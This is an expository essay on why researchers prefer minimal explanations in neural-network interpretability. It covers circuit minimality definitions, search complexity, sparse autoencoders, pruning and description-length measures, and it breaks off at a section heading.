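# Minimality as an explanatory virtue in interpretability, rule extraction and model compression

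## What is made small in circuits, dictionaries, rules and pruned networks

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in the field tend to prefer the smallest adequate explanation. If two sets of parts reproduce a behaviour equally well, they keep the set with fewer parts, and if two rules fit a network's decisions equally well, they keep the shorter one. Engineers who compress networks also prefer smaller ones, mostly to cut costs. This preference resembles Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not posit more than the facts require. Whether it is sound for neural networks depends on what researchers shrink and what they want the result for.

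### The parts of a network

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a picture or codes that stand for words, and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the usual form of a layer as σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers x by a table W, adds a second list b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each result, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. The entries of W and b are the weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the values the network computes from a particular input, so they change with the input. A neuron is a single position in a layer's output.

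Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and carries one list of numbers per token through all its layers. This running list is the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, can write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

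$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here h₀ encodes the input token, and the other terms are the contributions of each layer's two halves. The first half consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights to the positions up to that point and adds a weighted mix of their information. The second half, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each token separately. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can ask what the output would have been without a particular head.

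Ablation tests how much a network's output depends on a chosen component, such as a head, a neuron or a connection. The researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the component's activation and compares the output with that of the intact network. The replacement value can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or the value it takes on some other input. The choice matters because a component may put out nearly the same value on every input, and later layers may depend on that constant. Setting the component to zero removes the constant, while setting it to its average removes only what was specific to the current input.

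Researchers can use ablation in two ways. If they ablate a few components and the behaviour breaks, the behaviour depended on those components. They can also ablate everything except those components, which form a sufficient set if the behaviour survives. Researchers have to choose how closely the output must match the original for the behaviour to count as having survived.

Components are harder to count because many neurons respond strongly to several things that look unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a component is a place where computation happens, and a feature is a variable that the activations represent, such as whether a text is in French. Levine draws the simplest case, with five features in a plane whose directions point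 to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are active together, the activation is the sum of their directions, and reading off the first gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of the correct value of 1. An error of this size does little harm as long as few features are active at once, and a space of many dimensions has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions.

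Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. A neuron that responds to several features does not prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a counterexample in which two neurons store two features along perpendicular directions, which are then rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular. With or without superposition, the number of neurons in an explanation need not match the number of features they represent.

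### Four practices

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. They make it smaller by keeping fewer components. A standard example is the circuit for continuing repeated text, which predicts C after A B C A B. According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, two heads are enough for this in a small transformer that has two attention layers and no other layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token, so C carries information about B. At the second B, the later head attends to the position with that information and makes C the likely next token. The same survey reports that in larger models a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

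Researchers use dictionaries to try to undo superposition. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the dictionary's entries, or latents. The second penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token. This makes the number of latents active at once, known as L0, small, but the dictionary itself can be huge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and these recovered at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, though the dictionary was trained only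 on text. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Rule extraction aims to keep a rule's list of conditions short. Researchers have extracted rules from trained networks since the late 1980s, and *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) repeats a long-standing criticism that a rule fitted after training only approximates the network, so some gap in fidelity remains. (Fidelity here means behavioural faithfulness, or how closely a substitute's outputs match the full model's.) In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. Because Montreal is a Canadian city, a second rule has to suppress "English" after Montreal. In GPT-2 small, an early language model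 from OpenAI, they could describe a majority of the attention latents well with around 100 rules of the first type, but already in the first layer more than a quarter of the latents also had rules of the suppressing type. A single rule is easier to read, but a hundred rules with exceptions describe the latent's behaviour more closely.

Pruning reduces the number of weights in a trained network to save memory and time, while trying to keep its accuracy. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* that methods which prune in a single step remain effective when they remove 50 to 60% of the weights but degrade sharply beyond that. Their own method removes weights in stages and retrains a small share of the remaining weights between stages. On LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, it did best of the methods they compared at 90%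 removal, but average accuracy over seven tasks still fell from 60.2% to 38.8%. Simply deleting the smallest weights gave 32.8%.

### Small explanations and small models

Circuits and pruned networks are both produced by deleting parts of a model and checking what still works. For a circuit, the deletion is an experiment that leaves the full model unchanged, and the circuit is a claim about that model. A pruned network replaces the full model and can be useful without anyone understanding it. LLaMA-2-7B with nine tenths of its weights removed still has more than half a billion, too many for anyone to read through. A pruned network also does not necessarily explain the network it came from. If the pruning method adjusts the surviving weights, as that of Randrianantenaina and colleagues does, the pruned network may compute its outputs in a different way from the original.

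A dictionary, by contrast, has far more parts than the list of activations it describes. It counts as economical only because so few of those parts are in use at any moment.

One line of work makes both the model and the explanation small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from the start with most weights fixed at zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest model, and then looked for circuits in them. One such model needs a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. That circuit explains the sparse model, but applying the explanation to an ordinary network with the same ability would require further argument. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and each circuit they interpreted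 by hand took about a day of a researcher's work.

### Understanding, prediction and truth

People claim that the smallest result is the easiest to understand, that it best predicts what the full model will do on new inputs, and that it describes how the model really computes. They often treat these three claims as one, but the example of a car that will not start shows that they are different.

Suppose a car fails to start on some mornings, and its owner says that it won't start after rain. The mechanic says that the insulation on an ignition lead has a fine crack, and when water gets in, current leaks to the engine block instead of making a spark. The owner's explanation is shorter and anyone can understand it, and on the owner's street it predicts bad mornings about as well as the mechanic's. But it doesn't describe what happens in the engine, and it fails when circumstances change. The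 car will start after a rainy night if it was parked under a roof, and it may not start after a thick fog. The mechanic's explanation covers both cases.

A neighbour who blames the battery gives an even shorter explanation that is just as easy to grasp, but it is false. The owner who believes it will buy a new battery and be stranded the next time it rains. A short explanation can also be true, such as "the ignition lead leaks when wet", though this helps only a listener who knows what an ignition lead does. An engineer could instead simulate every current in the car. The simulation would be accurate and predict very well, but most drivers would learn nothing from it.

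Evidence that an explanation helps people understand a network has to come from people. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more often people predict a model's output correctly with an explanation than without one, and they warn that current practice rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. A compact explanation can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tie understanding closely to compression, but they point out that a zip file is compressed and no easier to understand than the original.

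Prediction concerns inputs that were not used to build the explanation. Two networks with equally low training error can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and Levine concludes that predicting such behaviour requires knowing which algorithm the network learned. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue for the same link using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When an apple has a label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP classifies the picture as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to a thing's picture and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to foresee. A true account of the mechanism can therefore help with prediction, but successful prediction does not establish that an account is true, as the owner's rule about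 rain shows.

A rule can predict the world or predict the network, and the two are easily confused. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolved concise rule sets to imitate neural networks on three clinical datasets. In most cases, the rule sets were slightly less accurate than the networks on familiar data and more accurate on unfamiliar data. The higher accuracy is useful to a doctor, but it also means that the rules disagree with the network on some unfamiliar cases, so they are an imperfect guide to what the network will do.

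An explanation can match a model's outputs without describing its mechanism correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require that the intermediate steps of an explanation match the model's intermediate activations, a standard they call explanatory faithfulness, also known as mechanistic faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) illustrates how far this standard can differ from matching outputs. Two research teams studied the same model on the same algorithmic task, and each produced a mechanism that appeared valid, but the mechanisms contradict each other, so at most one is right. Levine raises a similar doubt about dictionaries, asking whether a sparse autoencoder recovers features that the network uses or only supplies convenient coordinates for describing the activations. Templeton and colleagues concede that they lack rigorous methods for telling whether their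 latents capture the model's computation.

In philosophy of science, an explanatory virtue is a property that gives a reason to prefer one explanation to another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term for properties that reliably indicate truth, and they count simplicity among them. Under the first, broader definition, smallness could be a virtue if it aided understanding but did not indicate truth, or the reverse. "Smallest" is also ambiguous. A set from which nothing can be removed may still not be the set with the fewest members, and size can mean the number of parts or the number of bits. The question is when being smallest counts in an explanation's favour, and for which of the three claims.

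## What it means for a set of parts to be minimal

A circuit may break whichever single component is removed, yet still contain a much smaller circuit that does the same job. Whether it counts as minimal depends on the definition. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four definitions, the weakest of which comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). All four presuppose a test of behavioural faithfulness. Φ(C) means that the set C passes this test and is therefore a sufficient set.

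### Four definitions and one small network

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a network of six nodes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The output joins the six nodes by XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of the joined values are 1. The nodes compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

XORing any value with itself gives 0, so v₂ and v₃ cancel, v₄ and v₅ cancel, and the output is x₂. Ablating a node here means setting it to zero, which drops it from the sum. A set passes the test only if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

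| Notion | What C must satisfy besides Φ(C) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Φ fails after the removal of at least one particular member | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Φ fails after the removal of any single member | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} and {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Φ fails for every proper subset of C | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | Φ fails for every set in the network with fewer members than C | {v₁} |

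The full set of six is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ leaves an output of 0. Nothing more can be said for it, since v₆ does no work. Without v₆, the remaining five nodes are locally minimal. Removing v₁ from them leaves 0, removing v₂ or v₃ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₂, and removing v₄ or v₅ leaves x₁. (Hadad and colleagues offer these five nodes as their example of a quasi-minimal set, but the set meets the stronger definition too.)

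Local minimality considers only one removal at a time. No single node can be removed from {v₁, v₂, v₃}, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together. Subset-minimality rules out such sets by considering joint removals too, but a subset-minimal set may not be the smallest. The pair {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), which is x₂, and neither node is sufficient alone, since v₂ gives x₁ and v₄ gives x₁ ⊕ x₂. The pair is still twice the size of {v₁}, which is also sufficient.

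Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 are sufficient and five are subset-minimal: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. One explanation, based on {v₁}, is that the network copies the answer from an input. Another, based on {v₂, v₄}, is that it reconstructs the answer from two quantities that both depend on x₁. Both explanations fit the outputs perfectly, and subset-minimality is no reason to prefer either. Cardinal minimality favors {v₁}, but only because it contains fewer nodes.

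### Necessary nodes that the smallest set omits

Deleting v₂ from the whole network leaves nothing to cancel v₃, so the output becomes x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1. Yet the smallest sufficient set does not contain v₂. Ablating the nodes of the intact network one at a time shows that five are necessary, while a search for the smallest sufficient set finds one node. Both results are correct, because v₂ is necessary while v₃ is running, and v₃ is not running in the smallest set.

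Adolfi and colleagues make the same distinction between a set whose removal breaks the intact network and a minimal sufficient circuit, which fails in isolation if any member is removed. They also define a stricter kind of necessity, in which a necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so deleting it disables them all. In the XOR network, v₂ does not qualify because deleting it leaves the sufficient circuit {v₁} intact. The smallest sets that do qualify are {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₁, v₄, v₅}.

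The set {v₁} is enough to predict the network's output on every input, but a reader who took it for an account of the whole network would expect deleting v₂ to be harmless.

### Searching by deletion

The usual search for a small circuit starts from the full model and goes through its components in a fixed order. The researcher deletes a component if the rest still passes the test, and otherwise puts it back. With n components, this greedy pass takes n tests. The first time a component has to stay, the current set is quasi-minimal, because it fails the test without that component. After later deletions, the set may pass without it, but the researcher doesn't recheck it in a single pass. Hadad and colleagues therefore prove only that the pass reaches a quasi-minimal set at some point, not that it ends with one.

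Their exhaustive variant repeats the pass until it deletes nothing. The final pass shows that no remaining component can be deleted on its own, so the result is locally minimal. In the worst case each pass deletes only one component, so n components require n + (n − 1) + … + 1, or n(n + 1)/2, tests.

Adolfi and colleagues give a much faster search for a quasi-minimal set. Their method puts the components in order and considers the sets left after deleting the first one, the first two, and so on. The full model passes the test and the empty set fails it, so somewhere in this sequence a passing set is followed by a failing one. A binary search, which halves the range at each step, finds such a pair in about log₂ n tests, and the component that separates the two sets is a breaking point. For a network with a million components, this takes about 20 tests, compared with a million for the greedy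 pass and up to 500 billion for the exhaustive variant.

In the XOR network, the greedy pass deletes v₆ and keeps the other five nodes, in any order. Repeating the pass changes nothing. The binary search's result depends on the order. From v₁ to v₆, it makes two tests and returns the whole network. In the order v₁, v₃, v₅, v₆, v₂, v₄, it makes three tests and returns {v₂, v₄}, because it happens to delete three nodes at once. The binary search can therefore find a smaller set than the more thorough greedy pass, even though it has the weakest guarantee.

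Greedy deletion can keep more than five times as many nodes as necessary. Hadad and colleagues describe networks in which one unit passes on the input and any number of other units cancel in pairs. With m pairs, deleting units one at a time keeps all 2m + 1 units, although one would be enough.

### When adding a component can do harm

Deletion gets stuck in these networks because adding a part to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. For example, {v₁} is sufficient, but {v₁, v₂} is not. A test is monotone if every set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient.

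Under a monotone test, a single greedy pass ends on a subset-minimal set. Suppose instead that it ended on C and that some smaller set S inside C were sufficient. Some component c is then in C but not in S. When the researcher tried deleting c, the remaining components still included all of S, so by monotonicity they would have passed the test and c would have been removed, which contradicts c being in C. Local minimality and subset-minimality are also equivalent under a monotone test, because if a smaller set inside C were sufficient, at least one component could be deleted from C without failing the test.

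Computer scientists have long studied the monotone version of the problem. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020) gives the example of finding a minimal contradictory core in a set of logical clauses, meaning one that stops being contradictory if any clause is dropped. Adding clauses never removes a contradiction, so the test is monotone. An algorithm that relies only on whether a given set passes the test will work for any other problem of this form. *The Sets of Power* (2024) lists deletion as one of several such algorithms. Their guarantees carry over to circuit research only if the test used there is monotone, and the XOR network shows that it may not be with zero ablation.

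Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test is monotone. It requires the circuit to match the full model on a whole range of inputs, whatever values the components outside the circuit take from an equally wide or wider range. Moving a component into the circuit fixes it at its true value, which the test already covered, so the worst case cannot get worse. The proof also requires that any mixture of activations from different inputs be an activation pattern that some input in the range produces. This is a strong condition because components in a trained network tend to vary together.

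The XOR network shows why the condition is needed. Suppose the researcher replaces all nodes outside the circuit with their values on one other input. Then v₂ and v₃ still cancel when both are outside, so {v₁} passes, but {v₁, v₂} fails because v₂ and v₃ now follow different inputs. If each outside node can instead take either of its possible values independently, outside nodes no longer reliably cancel, so only sets that contain all of v₁ to v₅ are sufficient. This test is monotone and the greedy pass finds the smallest set, but that set now has five members.

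### Blocking sets

Even under monotonicity, greedy removal can miss the smallest set. If a behaviour survives whenever component a is intact or b and c both are, then {a} and {b, c} are both subset-minimal, but a greedy pass that tries removing a first will end on {b, c}.

Hadad and colleagues improve on this by using blocking sets. A blocking set is one whose removal leaves no sufficient set behind. In the example, {a, b} and {a, c} are blocking sets. Every sufficient set must include a member of each blocking set, or it would survive the removal. When the test is monotone, any set with a member in every blocking set is also sufficient. If it were not sufficient, everything outside it would form a blocking set in which it has no member, a contradiction. The smallest set with a member in every blocking set is therefore the cardinally minimal circuit, here {a}.

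Their algorithm collects blocking sets of one component, then of two, and so on. After each round, it computes the smallest set that contains at least one component from every blocking set found so far. No sufficient circuit can be smaller than this set, since blocking sets not yet found can only add requirements. If the set also passes the test, it is the smallest circuit. Finding such a set is hard in general, but existing solvers often handle it well.

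One experiment applied this method to a network of 34 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, using 50 images and blocking sets of up to three neurons. Each image took thousands of checks. No circuit from the greedy pass was smaller than the bound, and in some runs the greedy circuit was exactly the size of the bound, which makes it the smallest possible if the test is monotone. On a network this small, researchers can therefore sometimes confirm that a simple search has found the optimum.

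### How hard the smallest set is to find

Adolfi and colleagues ask how the effort of such searches grows with the network. They study multilayer perceptrons and distinguish circuits that must match the model on given inputs from circuits that must match it on all possible inputs. (They call these local and global, which has nothing to do with local minimality.)

Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. A proposed circuit is quick to check, but no known method finds one in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of finding a clique of k points in a graph, which is a group of k points that are all joined to one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each point, a neuron for each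 line and one output neuron. A line's neuron fires only if the neurons for both its end points are present, and the output neuron fires only if k(k − 1)/2 line neurons do, which is the number of lines in a clique of k points. A circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons (eight when k is 3) can therefore reproduce the output only if the graph has a clique of k points.

This network has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Approximating the smallest circuit is hard too, since under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one whose size relative to the smallest is arbitrarily close to one. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem is in a class that theorists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out every possible counterexample.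 It is also hard to find a small set whose deletion changes the intact network's output, or a small necessary circuit in the strict sense.

Some problems are tractable. The binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit for given inputs in polynomial time. Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another are easy to find. Checking whether a behaviour survives every deletion of up to k neurons from a suspected group is feasible if the group is small. For circuits that must match on one input, researchers can translate the problem for existing logic solvers, which often solve hard problems in practice. It is an open question whether a subset-minimal circuit can be found efficiently when its size does not matter.

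These are worst-case results that rely on networks built to encode graphs, and networks trained on text may differ. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though they think the experiments so far are evidence against this. Much redundancy would make sufficient circuits easier to find, but it would also produce more competing explanations. The results do rule out a fast general method that always returns the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which delete one component at a time, are suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this helps explain why the circuits they return often contain superfluous parts.

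### Minimal relative to what

Even a proof of cardinal minimality holds only for a particular test on a particular division of the network. Suppose a researcher treats v₂ and v₃ as one component of the XOR network, and v₄ and v₅ as another. Each merged component contributes nothing, so the greedy pass deletes both and arrives at {v₁}. The nodes compute what they did before, but now no component outside the smallest set is necessary. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the measured faithfulness of a language-model circuit changed when the ablation covered connections instead of nodes. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the chosen nodes is the more lenient test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that this test can make a circuit look better than it is, because the circuit's components may use connections that the search never identified.

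The choice of inputs matters as much. If x₁ is always 0, then v₄ alone gives the right output, and {v₄} is as small as {v₁}. Hadad and colleagues searched their digit network using three images at a time and found circuits averaging 12.6 neurons. When they allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.01, only 19% of these circuits were sure to stay within the permitted error. Circuits that provably held for all such changes averaged 15.8 neurons, and those that held for changes of up to 0.05 averaged 28.8 of the 34. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), a core limitation of circuit discovery is that swapping in equivalent examples of a concept can yield a substantially different circuit.

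The ablation method determines what the rest of the network contributes while the circuit runs. Replacing zeros with independently varying values raised the smallest set in the XOR network from one node to five. In a separate experiment on the digit network, Hadad and colleagues found circuits of 20.0 neurons with zero ablation and 19.2 with averages. They then let the ablated neurons take any values that slightly altered versions of the image could produce. Fewer than 60% of either kind of circuit passed this test, even though both kinds were larger than the circuits found using the test, which had 17.0 neurons. For the language-model circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, faithfulness was lower with values from other inputs than with averages, though the difference was clear only for nodes and not for connections. Faithfulness also rose when the average was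 taken over more texts.

The size of a minimal circuit also depends on the measure of faithfulness. On the digit network, Hadad and colleagues compared three requirements for circuits found from sampled images. On average, circuits needed 5.2 neurons to keep half of the winning digit's lead over the runner-up, 12.6 to keep the correct digit's score within 2 points, and 25.6 to keep all ten scores within 4 points. The last requirement took the most neurons despite its looser tolerance because it applied to every score.

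Finally, the size of a minimal set depends on the threshold chosen. When error was measured on the correct digit's score, raising the permitted error from 0.5 to 3 shrank the average circuit from 19.7 neurons to 9.4. If the XOR network only had to be right on half of its inputs, the smallest sufficient set would be empty, because a constant 0 is right whenever x₂ is 0. The search also reached an empty set in one run of the blocking-set experiment, where the test still held after every neuron had been removed. Hadad and colleagues left that run out of their results.

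## Counting parts and counting bits

Treating two nodes as one component changes a circuit's size without changing what the network computes. Measuring explanations in bits instead provides a uniform unit, but the number of bits depends on the code used to state the explanation, and choosing a code is about as hard as choosing the parts.

### Three measures

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define three measures of simplicity for an explanation E, and on each of them a lower value is better:

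$$\text{Pars}(E) = \text{number of entities in } E, \qquad \text{DL}(E) = |E|_B, \qquad K_U(E) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = E\}$$

Parsimony, Pars(E), counts the things that the explanation posits. Description length, DL(E), is the number of bits it takes to state E to someone who already knows a background theory B. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program p that prints E on a fixed universal machine U, meaning a machine that can run any program. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi abbreviate it as k(E).)

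Parsimony is the easiest to apply and the crudest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that it is often unclear what counts as an entity, and that a very complicated entity adds as much to the count as a trivial one. In a circuit, a single neuron and an attention head with thousands of weights each count as one component. Parsimony can also mean counting either individuals or kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* mentions the hypothesis that 12 rabbits damaged a lawn, which posits many individuals but only one kind of animal. Philosophers who appeal to Occam's razor usually count kinds. Circuit researchers usually count individuals, so by their measure twelve heads that all do the same job are less parsimonious than three heads with different jobs.

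A theory with fewer entities can also be longer. Alan Baker's entry *Simplicity* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Neptune. By positing an unseen planet, astronomers could explain the disturbed orbits of other planets without making the laws of motion longer and more complicated.

### Simplicity among the explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one part of an explanatory virtues framework, which draws on four philosophical accounts of explanation. Accuracy and co-explanation come from the Bayesian account. Accuracy is the probability P(x|E) that the explanation gives to the data in hand, and co-explanation is how much better it predicts the data jointly than one item at a time. Consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness come from Thomas Kuhn, where fruitfulness means success on data that was not available when the explanation was framed. The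 idea that a good explanation is hard to vary comes from David Deutsch, and the appeal to general laws comes from Carl Hempel.

They use an extreme case to show why accuracy is not enough. A complete record of a network's arithmetic on some input is accurate, consistent and testable, and it traces every causal step. But it teaches a reader almost nothing because it does not compress that arithmetic.

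Even so, they list simplicity among the virtues that interpretability methods neglect. Researchers mostly count components or active latents, and the framework's scoring rubric gives only partial credit for such counts. Sparse autoencoders already have an alternative that uses bits, but the field has not agreed on a better measure, so it has no common scale for comparing the accuracy and simplicity of explanations from different methods.

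The framework assumes that simplicity is a sign of truth, which is contested. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, follows the philosopher Bas van Fraassen and calls simplicity a pragmatic virtue, a reason to prefer a theory whether or not the theory is true.

### Bits for the rule and bits for the exceptions

A short explanation that gets most cases wrong is no bargain. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, calls the question of how much simplicity should count against other considerations the weighting problem. The minimum description length principle answers it by putting both sides in the same currency. It recommends the hypothesis H that minimises the length of a two-part code for the data D:

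$$L(H) + L(D \mid H), \qquad \text{where } L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H)$$

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the other term is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. An outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits in the best code, so a fair coin flip takes one bit and a nearly certain outcome takes almost none.

Suppose a network has ten binary inputs and a yes-or-no output. A table of its answers takes 1,024 bits, one for each possible input. A researcher finds a 30-bit rule that is wrong on 20 inputs. Naming an input takes 10 bits, so listing the exceptions takes 200 bits and the total is 230 (ignoring a few bits to say how many exceptions there are). A 90-bit rule with five exceptions comes to 140. A perfect rule takes 300 bits, which is more than either total. The 90-bit rule is the best choice here because its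 total is the smallest, even though it is neither the shortest rule nor an exact one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test for being hard to vary has nearly the same form. An explanation passes if no small edit raises the score log P(x|E) − k(E). If both terms are in bits, this score is the two-part total with its sign reversed. An explanation that passes is only a local optimum, so a quite different one might still score higher.

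### One function in two vocabularies

The rule is 30 bits long only in a particular language. The table compares two small languages for functions of four binary inputs. In both, a formula is a flat list of terms, and each term is an AND of one or more inputs. The OR language joins the terms with OR and allows negated inputs, while the XOR language joins them with XOR and has no negation. The table gives the total number of times inputs appear in the shortest formula.

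| Function | OR language | XOR language |
|---|---|---|
| At least one input is 1 | 4 | 32 |
| An odd number of inputs are 1 | 32 | 4 |

The OR language expresses "at least one" as x₁ or x₂ or x₃ or x₄. For "an odd number" it has to list all eight input patterns with an odd number of ones, and each pattern mentions all four inputs. With ten inputs, "at least one" takes 10 mentions of inputs and "an odd number" takes 5,120. The XOR language expresses "an odd number" as x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄. But x₁ ⊕ x₂ is 0 when both inputs are 1, so "at least one" needs the extra term x₁x₂, and with four inputs such corrections bring the formula to 15 terms. A method that extracts if-then rules uses something like the OR language, so a network that computes parity will look very complicated to the method's users.

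The contrast would be smaller if the OR language allowed definitions. A user could then define a ⊕ b once, as (a and not b) or (b and not a), and use the new symbol freely, so the translation would add only the fixed length of that definition.

### Shortest programs

Kolmogorov complexity generalises this remedy. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first receives an interpreter, a program that translates the other machine's instructions. The invariance theorem, which dates from the 1960s, follows directly. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

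$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The constant c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, and it does not depend on x. It hardly matters for data that run to billions of bits, but it may determine which of two explanations is shorter when both are short enough for a person to read. Suppose c is 1,000 bits, and that on U one explanation takes 300 bits and its rival 350. Under the theorem, either could be shorter on V, because the order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap is more than 2c, or 2,000 bits, which is more than the combined length of both explanations.

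We can even design a universal machine V that gives a chosen explanation E a one-bit description. V prints E when its program is the single bit 0, and when a program starts with 1, V runs the remaining bits as U would. Every other explanation's shortest description is at most one bit longer on V than on U.

Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general. If some program could compute it, a short program could use that one to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity. In practice, researchers can only find upper bounds on it.

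Another reason not to equate the shortest program with the best explanation is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, discusses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. Its Kolmogorov complexity is low because the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce it exactly. But this short program does not show how the trained network chooses a move, and anyone who wanted to find out from it would have to repeat the training.

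### Grue, and some replies

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of this dependence on vocabulary. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally short and fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first examined later. The definition of grue mentions a date, but so would the definition of "green" for a speaker who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen".

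Interpretability researchers can have the same problem when they label latents, because a one-word label is short even if it covers unrelated cases.

Baker reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that information theory at least partly answers the charge, because some measures of length become independent of the language in the long run. The answer is only partial because of the additive constant. Another reply is that some predicates match natural kinds, or real divisions in the world, and that only these should serve as primitives. But even in physics and biology it can be hard to say what makes a new kind. Baker asks whether a new arrangement of known subparticles or a new species would count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly require a valid explanation to refer to real entities within the model. In a neural network, though, these entities are often what the researcher is trying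 to find. A count of bits that presupposes them cannot pick them out, so evidence such as ablation has to identify them first.

Goodman himself preferred predicates with a long record of successful use. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that appeals to parsimony always rest on background assumptions specific to the subject, which the B in |E|_B can represent. Two researchers who both take linear algebra and the transformer architecture for granted can compare the lengths of their explanations. They have to fix B beforehand, or one of them could add a favored explanation to B and then count its length as zero. Measuring length relative to a shared B seems the most workable reply for interpretability, although the resulting ranking holds only for people who accept B.

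Sometimes there is evidence for preferring one way of counting. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies small networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Such networks can use several algebraic building blocks, and they learn one four-dimensional block far more often than another of the same dimension. The two blocks are equally simple if we count dimensions, but the smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common block and 100 for the rare one. In this case the number of neurons tracks what training tends to find, which is not the same as what a person finds simple.

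### Pricing an explanation by the proof it allows

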